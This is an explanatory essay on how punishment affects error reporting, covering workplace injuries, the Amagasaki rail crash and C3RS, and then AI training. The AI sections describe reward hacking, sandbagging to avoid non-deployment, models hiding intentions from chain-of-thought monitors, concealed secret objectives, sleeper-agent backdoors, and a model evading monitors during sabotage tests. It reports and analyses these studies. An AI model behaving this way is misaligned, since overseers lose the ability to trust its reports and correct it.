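Recorded injuries tend to fall when unemployment rises. One explanation is that work becomes safer in a recession because employers hire fewer inexperienced people and the pace slows. In *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, Boone and van Ours (2006) proposed that workers report fewer accidents because they fear that reporting one will get them dismissed first, and losing a job is worse when other jobs are scarce.

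In their model, a worker reports an injury only if

compensation ≥ value of the job with a clean record − value of the job after a report

A worker reports an injury when the compensation, which rises with severity, outweighs what he stands to lose by reporting. That loss is greater when unemployment is high, because dismissal then does him more harm. In a recession, an injury therefore has to be more serious before reporting it is worthwhile. A strained back that he would have reported in a boom may go unrecorded, even though just as many workers strain their backs.

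Boone and van Ours used fatal accidents to test whether recorded injuries fall in recessions because work becomes safer or only because workers report less. Reporting a death doesn't depend on the worker, and colleagues, police and relatives will normally know about it. Safer work should reduce both deaths and recorded injuries, while less reporting by workers should reduce only recorded injuries.

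This check works better for injured employees than for harmed patients, because a death on a building site is usually an obvious accident, while a patient's death can look like the result of illness.

Comparing deaths with other accidents can also show differences in how countries record injuries. Ireland recorded 73 deaths and about 3,000 other accidents in 1991, roughly 40 accidents for every death. Finland recorded 74 deaths and 103,000 other accidents in 1990, about 1,400 for every death. Irish accidents can hardly have been more than 30 times as likely to kill as Finnish ones. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because an injury had to keep someone off work for at least four days to be counted in Ireland and three days in Finland, but most of it probably comes from differences in how completely the two countries recorded minor accidents.

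Because of such differences, Boone and van Ours looked at changes within each of 16 countries between 1975 and 2001, allowing for each country's own average and long-term trend. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in accidents for each 1% rise in the unemployment rate, was −0.32 for non-fatal accidents, so recorded non-fatal accidents would fall by about 20% if unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%. For fatal accidents the elasticity was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

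Deaths are rare, so the estimate for them is less certain. The published figures imply a rough 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.1, which allows for a small fall in deaths but not one as large as the fall in recorded injuries. Changes in employment and working hours had no clear effect on either kind of accident, as one would expect if inexperience and fatigue did not explain the pattern. The link between unemployment and recorded injuries was about half as strong in countries with generous unemployment benefits, where losing a job does less harm.

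Work may still get safer in a recession with respect to minor injuries but not deaths, because fatal and minor accidents often have different causes. If a warehouse slows down, its staff may strain their backs less often while the risk of a fatal fall stays the same. Reported injuries would then decline without a decline in deaths, even if workers reported every injury. The result for unemployment benefits is harder to explain this way, since benefits have no obvious effect on the pace of work. But countries with generous benefits may differ from the others in other relevant ways, such as having stronger job protection.

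*Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) used Austrian records that link individual workers to their firms. Workers who had reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later, and workers at firms where dismissals seemed likely reported fewer moderate accidents. The first result suggests that workers have reason to fear reporting an injury, although an injured worker may also lose a job because of poor health or careless work. The second is stronger evidence of underreporting because workers can choose to hide moderate injuries.

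### The US rule on retaliation

OSHA criticized some of these practices before it wrote a rule against them. In a March 2012 memo, it warned that rewarding workers for few or no injuries might break its rules on retaliation and record-keeping, according to *Employer Safety Incentive Programs Might be Unlawful*, a note to employers from the law firm Bracewell. OSHA also objected to disciplining an employee for breaking a safety rule if the employer had learned of the breach only from that employee's injury report. This objection resembles the ban on using ASRS reports against pilots.

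In May 2016 OSHA issued a rule that required employers to have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries. A procedure was not reasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting. The rule also banned retaliation against employees who reported an injury. Such retaliation was already illegal, but OSHA could act only if the employee filed a complaint, which the employee might be afraid to do. The new rule let OSHA act without a complaint.

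The dispute was mainly about OSHA's interpretation of the rule, which cast doubt on automatic drug tests after accidents. *Will Post-Accident Drug Testing Still Be Allowed Under New OSHA Rules?*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, called the criticism of this interpretation justifiable and noted that many employers had such tests. OSHA delayed the effective date to 1 December and sent its local offices guidance on 19 October. The firm's *Should We Eliminate Automatic Post-Accident Drug Testing Because of OSHA's New Rule?* advised employers not to change their testing policies until the courts or OSHA clarified the position.

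In October 2018 OSHA interpreted the rule more permissively. It said employers could use drug tests after accidents and bonuses for low injury rates to promote safety, but not to penalize someone for reporting an injury. An employer investigating an accident could test everyone whose conduct might have contributed, rather than only the person who reported an injury. A bonus for low injury rates was acceptable if the employer made sure it did not discourage reporting, for example by also rewarding employees who pointed out hazards.

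For drug tests, this interpretation puts more weight on the employer's purpose than on the effect on employees. Even if the retail chain's managers sincerely wanted to reduce drug use and accidents, employees could still have hidden their injuries to avoid the test. Testing everyone involved in an accident would reduce the penalty for being the one who reports it, but an employee who strains her back alone in a stockroom would still be the only person to test.

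The 2018 interpretation did not repeal the ban on retaliation, and OSHA left the ban in place in 2023 when it required more employers to submit detailed injury records. Those records come from the employers' own logs, so they omit any injuries that employers did not log.

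## Punishment and close-call reporting on two railways

A train driver who overshoots a platform can't hide it from the conductor and passengers, but he can try to make the error look smaller. On 25 April 2005, a driver for the West Japan Railway Company (JR West) asked his conductor to understate an overrun. Less than three minutes later, their train derailed at Amagasaki, near Osaka, killing the driver and 106 passengers and injuring 562 people.

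JR West punished drivers for small errors. Since 2007 some American railroads have instead protected employees who report such errors. Researchers checked whether derailments became rarer at the first four sites to do this.

### The morning of the Amagasaki derailment

The driver made his first serious mistake that morning at 8:54, when he drove an empty train into Takarazuka station too fast. The automatic train stop, which brakes a train if its driver doesn't respond properly to a warning, stopped it. The rules required him to call the dispatcher before resetting the device, but he reset it without calling. According to the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2007), the official accident report, he then probably stayed in the cab for nearly three minutes, when about one was normal. When the conductor asked him about the stop, he walked past without answering.

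The train left Takarazuka at 9:04, now carrying passengers. At Itami the driver braked too late and stopped 72 meters past the mark. Investigators thought he might still have been preoccupied with the call he had not made, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's summary of the accident report, *福知山線列車脱線事故に係る鉄道事故調査報告書の概要*. The train had been about 34 seconds late before the overrun, and after he reversed to the platform it left 80 seconds late.

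The driver then rang the conductor on the train's internal phone. The conductor could not recall the exact words but remembered something like "Could you knock a bit off?", and took it as a request to report a shorter overrun. He answered that they had gone quite a long way. At that moment a passenger knocked on the glass to demand an apology for the delay, and the conductor hung up. He told investigators that the driver, who could not see the passenger, might have thought the conductor was angry.

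The conductor apologized to the passengers and radioed the dispatcher. He believed the train had overrun by 30 or 40 meters, but he wanted to help the driver, whom he knew by sight, and he had heard that the company did not treat drivers harshly for overruns of about 5 meters. Five seemed too few, so he reported 8. The dispatcher noticed that the delay was long for an 8-meter overrun but thought that passengers getting on and off might explain the extra time.

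The investigators concluded that the driver was probably listening closely to this radio conversation. The train passed the point where he should have started braking within about five seconds of the dispatcher repeating the figure of 8 meters. It entered a curve at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70 km/h. The driver began braking about 20 meters into the curve, and four seconds later the first car tipped over.

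### Retraining as a punishment

JR West sent drivers who made errors to *nikkin kyōiku*, or "day-shift education". They had to write long reports repenting of their mistakes, and some had to pull weeds or cut grass. The driver at Amagasaki had already been through this retraining. An annex to the accident report, published by the Japan Transport Safety Board, includes an eight-page record of the company questioning him about an overrun in June 2004 and a list of the reports he had to write during retraining.

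The company also tried to deter concealment by imposing harsher retraining or discipline on drivers who failed to report an error, or lied about it, than on those who admitted it. Whether this works depends on the chance of discovery. If, for example, an admitted error brings a penalty of 1 and a concealed error brings a penalty of 2 when discovered, a driver who cares only about the penalty will conceal the error whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. JR West could have raised that chance with better recording equipment, which the commission recommended, or lowered the penalty for an honest report.

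### How the investigators weighed the causes

The investigators worded their findings more cautiously as they moved away from the physical evidence. They presumed that late braking had caused the derailment. The driver had died, so they could not ask him what he had been thinking, but they thought he had braked late because he was following the radio conversation and thinking up excuses, partly for fear of retraining. They said only that the company's way of managing drivers may have contributed to the phone call and the distraction.

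The investigators were more confident that punishment had kept JR West from learning about hazards. Incidents like those of that morning had happened before, but drivers had not reported them and the company had done nothing to prevent them. The investigators thought the prospect of retraining or discipline was one reason the drivers had stayed silent.

JR West could have prevented the crash without changing how it treated drivers. On 94 of its curves, it already had equipment that automatically slowed trains approaching too fast. The equipment was not in use on this line, partly because the company had been slow to decide to install it. By a simple calculation, a train would overturn on the Amagasaki curve at 104 km/h, yet trains could approach it at 120 km/h, so the investigators thought JR West should have given this curve priority. Speed control would have worked whatever had distracted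 the driver, so its absence explains the deaths more directly than the retraining does.

The transport ministry had not required such equipment either. It said it had told JR West about two earlier freight derailments on curves. The investigators thought the ministry had not acted because nobody had been hurt in them. The ministry seems to have judged the hazard by its outcome, much as Parkland Hospital judged its nurses.

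The timetable was a weaker cause. It had no slack and allowed about five seconds too few for the stop at Kawanishi-Ikeda, just before Itami, but more than half of the 80-second delay came from the overrun. A tight timetable could still have made the driver more anxious about losing time. The Japan Times' *Driving a train under pressure* (2007), an editorial on the draft accident report, treated the pressure from management as more important than the excessive speed.

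According to *JR 西日本福知山線事故課題検討会の報告（1）* (2011), a newsletter from the pilots' association ALPA Japan, some victims and relatives thought the official conclusion put too much blame on the driver because the section on causes named only his speeding. They met JR West 16 times to produce a report of their own. Their complaint is partly right. The official statement of cause also mentions the retraining, but the report discusses the missing speed control and the timetable elsewhere.

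The Japan Times' *Accident report leaked to JR West* describes how a member of the investigating commission gave the draft report to JR West's president before publication and called for the deletion of a passage unfavorable to the company. The published report still contained the main finding against JR West, criticizing it for leaving the curve without speed control.

### What JR West changed

The commission recommended that railways encourage staff to report incidents, for example through non-punitive reporting. It also told JR West to improve practical driving training and to make its retraining useful for preventing accidents instead of relying on appeals to the right attitude.

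JR West has since accepted much of the criticism. In *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路*, a Chinese translation of its account of the lessons from the crash, the company calls the derailment an organizational accident and asks why it managed its crews in a way that people regarded as punitive. In its safety plan for 2023 to 2027, *JR 西日本集團鐵道安全考動計畫 2027*, it praises staff for stopping trains without hesitation when safety is in doubt. 伍, 施 and 賴 (2023), Taiwanese railway officials who visited the company, concluded in *鐵道安全管理系統 SMS精進作為考察* that it had moved from putting punctuality first to putting safety first.

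The officials learned this largely from JR West's managers, and managers often see their organizations as less punitive than their staff do. Permission to stop a train also doesn't protect a driver who reports an overrun from discipline. To show that drivers now trust the company, JR West would need to compare the overruns drivers report with those on the trains' recorders, as British Airways did with its flight data.

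### Protected reports on American railroads

American railroad workers had another reason to keep quiet. Under a 1908 federal law, an injured worker must prove that the railroad was negligent to be compensated, and receives less if he was partly at fault. Each side therefore has a financial reason to blame the other. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) write in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* that this made it harder to discuss openly why accidents happened.

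The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, started the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007. The FRA pays for C3RS and NASA operates it. The system is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, ASRS. A federal statistics agency also handled reports during the pilots.

Suppose a crew drives a train through a wrongly set switch and damages the switch. In the system that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2014) describes, a crew member sends a written report to NASA, whose staff may call to ask for more details. They combine it with any other reports of the same event, remove the names and send it to a peer review team of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector at the railroad. The team looks for the causes and recommends changes, and a group of senior managers helps carry out those that the team can't arrange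 locally. The railroad then tracks the results and tells employees about them.

The reporter can receive a waiver that protects against discipline by the railroad and enforcement by the FRA. The FRA, the railroad and the unions set the conditions in a written agreement for each site, according to NASA. The railroad also avoids FRA penalties for the reported event. If managers would otherwise need to know about the event, as with the damaged switch, the crew must also tell them promptly to get the waiver. The waiver covers such an event only if it injured nobody and fell below an FRA reporting threshold. A crew therefore loses this protection if the same mistake hurts someone, just as a pilot loses the ASRS waiver after an accident.

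The railroad's own managers sit on the C3RS peer review team, so the team can get a reported problem fixed more easily than NASA can with an ASRS alert.

### Derailments at the four pilot sites

Ranney and colleagues studied parts of two freight railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and two passenger railroads, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. They followed each site for five years and collected data in a baseline, a middle and a final phase. They interviewed participants, surveyed staff and used the companies' records to track derailments, injuries and discipline. These are the outcomes that improved:

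| Outcome | Sites that improved |
|---|---|
| Derailments | 3 of 4 (20% to 41% fewer) |
| Injuries | 1 of 4 (18% fewer during heavy use of the system) |
| Discipline hearings | 2 of 4 |
| Safety culture | 4 of 4 |

The derailment figures are the most valuable result because they came from company records, not from the confidential reports, and a derailment, like a death on a building site, is hard to hide.

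However, not all of the falls in derailments were statistically significant. For rare events, a rough test is

z = (before − after) ÷ √(before + after)

where a value below about 2 could easily be due to chance. If a site had 100 derailments before the program and 59 in an equally long period afterward, z would be 3.3. A fall from 100 to 80 gives only 1.5, and at a small site even a fall from 10 to 6 gives only 1.

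The measures also varied by site. The 41% fall at one site was in derailments caused by human factors, while the 30% fall at another applied to periods when employees used the system heavily. Managers may also have paid more attention to safety in those periods, which could have reduced derailments by itself. The evaluators looked at several types of data to choose suitable measures for each site, and this flexibility makes it easier to find an improvement somewhere.

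The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that nobody assigned railroads to the program at random. It combined measurements over time with comparisons across the four sites. All four had the program, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without it. The sites started at different times, which makes it less likely that one national event caused all the improvements, but a gradual decline in derailments across the industry could still have contributed. Similar rail yards without the program would have been a better comparison.

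The fall in discipline hearings, like the fall in suspensions at Mersey Care, suggests that managers kept their side of the agreement, not that employees made fewer mistakes.

Workers' answers about safety culture improved at all four sites, and Ranney and colleagues concluded that relations between supervisors and employees could get better. In *Confidential close call reporting proving worth*, the rail union SMART repeated the FRA's finding of better labor relations. The union's support carries some weight because its members would suffer if managers misused the reports. But the survey measures opinions, and the people who answered at the end may have differed from those who answered at the start.

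The evaluators were not fully independent either. The FRA paid for both the program and the study, and one of its employees was an author. The Volpe Center, a federal transportation research center, helped run the pilots and supplied the lead author. The FRA also publicized favorable results before the study ended, for example in *Another C3RS Site Improves Safety at Midterm* (2013). Still, Ranney and colleagues reported that derailments had not improved at one site and that some results were not significant.

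C3RS probably provides the best available evidence that protected reporting can reduce accidents as well as increase reports. The Danish runway figures depended on what pilots chose to report, and Edwards found no link between just culture programs and hospitals' safety results. But the C3RS evidence is only moderately strong, and it concerns the whole program, including both repairs and waivers. Ranney and colleagues found that detailed reports were more useful than large numbers of them, and that sites could carry out only a limited number of repairs. Railroads also had trouble tracking these repairs, which makes it harder to link a fall in derailments to particular reports.

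### Which railroads take part

By 2019, eight railroads were taking part, two of them from the original pilots. The number of unions had grown from two to 15, and the program had expanded beyond train crews to include maintenance staff. But no dedicated freight railroad remained, so both freight pilots had ended. Derailments had fallen at three of the four pilot sites, so at least one freight railroad had left despite an improvement. Ranney and colleagues concluded that the program lasts only if managers, unions and the FRA agree on how it should work, including which reports protect employees from discipline.

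C3RS has since returned, as a pilot, to one of the largest railroads, known as Class I, which include the major freight lines. In July 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) published *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration*. Its stated aim was to document how the railroad carried out the pilot. Volpe consulted the railroad's safety managers and peer review team and examined documents. Testing the pilot's effect on safety would also require derailment figures from before and after.

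## Penalties and confessions in the training of AI models

A waiver can remove a railroad employee's fear of reporting a close call, but the employee still decides whether to report it. An AI developer has more control, because it can train a model to report honestly. In 2025 OpenAI tried this by rewarding a model for truthful reports on its own conduct. Developers also penalize misbehavior they detect, and researchers have begun to measure whether models then behave better or only hide their misbehavior.

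### How training can reward a false report

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that score well more likely and outputs that score badly less likely. A common method, GRPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, for example eight.
2. A grader, which may be a program or another model, gives each answer a score, the reward.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer.
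4. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

A penalty is therefore just a lower score. If two of the eight answers score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successful answers get +0.75 and the others −0.25. The calculation does not depend on how an answer earned its score. If one of the two passed a programming test by deleting the part it would have failed, training encourages that as much as it encourages working code. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

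The same process can teach a model to misreport its own work, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, showed with small models. In one of their tasks, a model had to judge whether a computer program was correct. A model that finds a bug can prove it by giving an input on which the program fails. Tests cannot prove that a program is correct, because the next input might still break it. The researchers therefore paid for the answer "correct" without checking it:

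| Model's answer | Program is correct | Program is buggy |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | b | b (a bluff) |
| "Buggy", with a valid example | impossible | r |
| "Buggy", without a valid example | 0 | 0 |

A bluff always pays b. An honest attempt pays r only if the example works, which happens with probability p. Training should then favor honesty on buggy programs if

p × r ÷ b > 1

One of the models found a valid example in 73.5% of its attempts. If a valid example and a bluff both receive a reward of 1, an honest attempt averages only 0.735, so training teaches the model to bluff. Training favors honest attempts only if the reward for a valid example is at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Bluffing is rewarded more on average because honest attempts sometimes fail and a failed attempt receives less than a bluff, even though nothing in this setup penalizes honesty itself.

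Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school math problems where the model could answer "I don't know". They said honesty had collapsed if the model gave the honest kind of answer on at most 20% of the items where it could have bluffed. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, though some came close on the way. Early in training, the model also learns to answer "correct" from the programs that really are correct, and this spills over to the buggy ones. The full condition is therefore

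p × r ÷ b > 1 + κ

where κ is the strength of the spillover. It shrinks once the model handles the correct programs reliably, and honesty can then recover.

Honesty also survived in some runs slightly below the threshold, because practice made the model better at proving its honest answers. To check this, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the checker's initial average rate. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68% to 85%, but collapsed in all four with the lottery. A model can therefore learn to report honestly if it gets better at the work soon enough.

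Increasing the reward for honesty helped only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the reward for reporting faults was so large that both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

On some of the puzzles, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal states after the model had largely stopped answering honestly. The model had apparently kept the information and learned not to report it. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unchecked answers, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger systems. But graders in real training often can't check everything.

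### How OpenAI rewards confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers the user as usual. The model then receives a further message requesting a report, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, states whether the answer satisfied each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score determines the reward for the confession and never affects the reward for the answer.

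Suppose a model can't solve a programming task and cheats, and the grader misses it, so the answer earns full marks. The model keeps those marks whether it then confesses or denies cheating. A second grader scores the confession, and the model earns extra marks for admitting that it cheated but none if it denies cheating and this grader notices.

OpenAI compares this with a church confessional, because "nothing the model says in its confession is held against it during training". In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, four of the researchers (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likened the method to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in. They added that a real tip line doesn't let people keep what they gained from the misconduct. The confessions are not quite anonymous either, since the developer knows which answer each one is about.

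The ban on using ASRS reports against pilots is a closer match to OpenAI's treatment of confessions. The FAA could still act on what a controller saw on radar, and OpenAI's grader can still mark down an answer if it detects the cheating without the confession. In the inequality for the decision to report, the confession does not raise q, the chance of a sanction, and the honesty reward raises G, the reporter's gain from reporting.

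But a model that learned to fool the first grader might learn to fool the second as well. Barak and colleagues expect this to happen less, because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. Their example is a model with a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, which earns more by cheating. It might also have a 50% chance of getting away with a false denial. But it can easily show how it cheated, so an honest confession should convince the second grader more than half the time. Honesty then pays, because

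chance that the grader accepts an honest confession > chance that it accepts a false denial

This is Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison with equal payments for both answers, and their results suggest where the method could fail. OpenAI's confession grader can't determine with certainty whether the model misbehaved. If it accepts most denials, denying becomes the safer choice for the model. The risk is probably greatest for misbehavior that leaves little evidence, where developers most need a confession.

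### What the tests of confessions found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks unlike those in its training. The tests were meant to provoke reward hacking, invented facts, failures to follow instructions, and scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that developers did not intend). On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

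As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% is a share of all answers, so it is not equivalent to a reporting rate, which would be the share of violations that the model confessed. The same 4.4% would mean that the model confessed to nine in ten violations if it broke its instructions in 44% of answers, but to only six in ten if it broke them in 11%.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to identify its own mistake. Hospital staff likewise left much harm unreported because they did not see it as something to report.

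OpenAI also had a model write sentences of specified lengths and scored the results with a grader it knew was bad at counting words. The model learned to put labels such as "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. The same grader scored the confessions, yet these improved until the model admitted nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues think this happened because a grader that can't find a mistake can still check one the model points out.

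The sample confession that OpenAI published, in paraphrase, is less complete than it could be. It admits that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words and mentions the labels, but it describes the answer as a failed attempt. The developer learns that the answer is wrong but has to work out that the labels could mislead a grader.

A later analysis compared confessions before and after training, using a somewhat improved version of the method. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report plainly that it had failed an objective, instead of reporting that it was unsure whether the misbehavior had happened.

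The results varied by test and seemed to get worse on one for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. That test included a warning that the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say explicitly that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. The omission still matters, because a developer can see wrong answers without a confession but would find it much harder to discover the reason for them.

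### Whether the training made the model more honest

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose group works on similar methods, found it hard to tell whether confession training was meaningfully better than asking a model to confess. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training. The tests also gave the model a reason to misbehave but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards. Marks guessed that the training made confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

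Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu of OpenAI accepted much of this. Barak agreed that the tests were not designed to provoke dishonest confessions and that the untrained model did well. Wu reported that his team had checked the untrained model's errors and found no deliberate omissions. This supports Marks, because training cannot reduce deliberate omissions in tests where the untrained model made none.

Wu had a better answer to another of Marks's suspicions, that the model had simply learned what its grader rewarded. The tests used a different grader, which checked whether the confession described the specific misbehavior, and Marks gave up that explanation. But Wu added that the trained model confessed slightly more often on some tests even when it had done nothing wrong, so part of the gain could come from the model being readier to admit fault.

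Wu then pointed to the experiment with the weak grader, in which the confessions improved while the answers got worse. Marks wanted to see the same experiment without the confession reward. He thought confessions might improve anyway, because a model that learns to cheat may also get better at recognizing cheating. Barak expected that without the reward they would stay the same. OpenAI had trained a comparison model without confessions for its main tests but not for this experiment, so the disagreement remains open.

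A more thorough confession is still useful to a developer, whatever its cause. But Marks is right that simply asking for honesty is a hard baseline to beat. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered questions while a request for data was still pending. In 73 of 100 cases, its answer did not mention the problem. Adding an instruction to be honest reduced that number to 9. In an earlier study with GPT-5.5, the same instruction had cut omissions from 59% to 2%.

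The researchers also had the model fill in a structured record alongside its answer. There were then 70 omissions, close to the original number, and the record matched the answer. Having a second place to report a problem was not enough by itself to make the model mention it. OpenAI's confessions differ in that the model writes them after its answer and training rewards their honesty.

### Models that admit to secret aims

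A stricter test gives the model a reason to lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a secret objective alongside its ordinary task and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, the model booked flights for a group and had secret instructions to use only American Airlines, however expensive. When asked afterwards, the model always denied having a secret objective.

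The researchers then trained the model to imitate 770 short examples that had nothing to do with secret aims, without using rewards. In each example, the model answered a school-level question and then truthfully stated whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong.

After this training, the model almost always admitted that it had a secret aim. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret aims detected with the share of positive results that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. When there was no secret aim, the model falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. Follow-up questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

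After the training, the model pursued its secret aims about as often as before and was no easier for a monitoring program to catch. The training had changed only what the model reported. The change is useful for detection, but a developer would still have to deal with the behavior.

The secret aims were written in the model's instructions, so the model could answer honestly just by repeating them. An aim picked up during training would be harder to report, because the model might have no such description to repeat. Marks also said he had learned from one of the researchers that the training had almost no effect without the wrong answers in the first step. He concluded that training on honest reports helps only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest.

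His own group found some support for this. When it trained models to be more honest in ordinary conversation, honest answers rose from 27% to 52% across five tests, three of which used models that the researchers had deliberately trained to lie. A section reserved for honest statements did no better than this general training, which is a reason for caution about the separate channel in OpenAI's method.

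*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a stronger form of separation. The developer trains the honest reporter in an add-on set of internal numbers and switches them off while the model does its normal work, so training the reporter cannot change that work. Confession training adjusts the same numbers the model uses for everything, so it could in principle affect the main answers too.

Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers examined models with 14 hidden traits and asked each model about itself in three ways. Confession rates varied greatly with the trait and the question. A comparison model with none of the traits still produced a specific and alarming confession, whose details largely followed the wording of the question. Developers therefore need to check confessions against other evidence, or they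 will sometimes try to fix problems that do not exist.

### What happens when developers penalize misbehavior

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it. To reduce that behavior, developers also have to change how they train the model's main answers, often by penalizing the bad behavior they detect.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, gave an early reason to doubt that such training works. Researchers trained models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. Because they had trained in the misbehavior deliberately, the result could not show how penalties affect misbehavior that a model picks up by itself. Later experiments have tested that question more directly, with mixed results.

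*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence in favor of penalties. It penalized a small coding model for detected cheating, and cheating fell from 82–91% of the model's passing solutions to 1–5%, while the detector remained accurate. Penalizing detected misbehavior therefore does not always teach a model to conceal it.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. OpenAI researchers found in *CoT Monitoring* that a monitor with access to this reasoning was much better at noticing reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI also reported in March 2025 that penalizing bad intentions visible in a model's reasoning can lead the model to hide them without ending the misbehavior.

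These findings are compatible. A penalty discourages whatever the grader detects. The model will probably stop cheating if that is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, but if it is easier to leave its plan to cheat out of the written reasoning, training may teach it to do that instead. Drivers at JR West had a similar choice between making fewer errors and making their errors look smaller.

Even a large fall in misbehavior can be hard to interpret. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training models to follow rules against covert actions made such actions much rarer but did not eliminate them. The models often recognized that they were being tested, so they might have behaved worse when they did not expect anyone to be checking.

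*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an older example of right behavior for the wrong reason. Researchers rewarded a game-playing model for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the model learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A model that behaves well only in tests would have made the same kind of mistake about what its trainers wanted, and the tests alone would not reveal it.

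### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

One precaution is to let monitors read a model's reasoning but keep it from the graders that set its reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests this could help because the reasoning may contain information that training discourages in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. If nobody scores the reasoning, the model gains nothing directly by leaving such an intention out. Aviation has a similar separation, in which NASA receives pilots' reports but cannot punish the pilots.

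Developers have found it hard to keep models' reasoning hidden from the graders used in training. When OpenAI built a system to scan for such mistakes, it discovered that some of its graders had seen the reasoning of models in training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that the affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes.

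OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect. The graders' scores had not changed measurably, and neither had its measure of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's conduct. Redwood mostly agreed but pointed out that a model might have mentioned worrying aims in only one in a thousand affected episodes and learned to stop, which OpenAI's general measure could miss. The reviewer put the chance that the model had learned to leave out such aims, or something similarly concerning, at about 3%. Training runs are also so large that even a small affected share may involve more training than most experiments on the subject.

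Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. A technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random episodes would probably have caught the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000, though a reviewer would still have had to know what to look for.

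Redwood thought these accidents were not the main reason Anthropic's models revealed less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Training that scores only the final output can also change the reasoning, because a model doesn't sharply distinguish the two. A new model may inherit the problem if developers train it on text from an older one. Keeping graders away from the reasoning is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

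In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed.

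These were mostly tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they show Astra's abilities more than its tendencies. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehavior roughly half as often as Sol.

The number of flags, like the number of error reports, can fall even when the number of problems doesn't. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 cases. If Astra draws 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, or 100 times at half that rate. OpenAI's other tests make a real improvement more likely, and nothing it reported suggests that detection fell by half in ordinary use. But some of the drop in flags could come from lower monitorability, so the number by itself is weaker evidence that Astra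 behaves better than it would be if monitoring had stayed equally good.

OpenAI's overview does not explain the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of a design called looped Transformers alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would take the approach further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. The experts were not necessarily alarmed because the design made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

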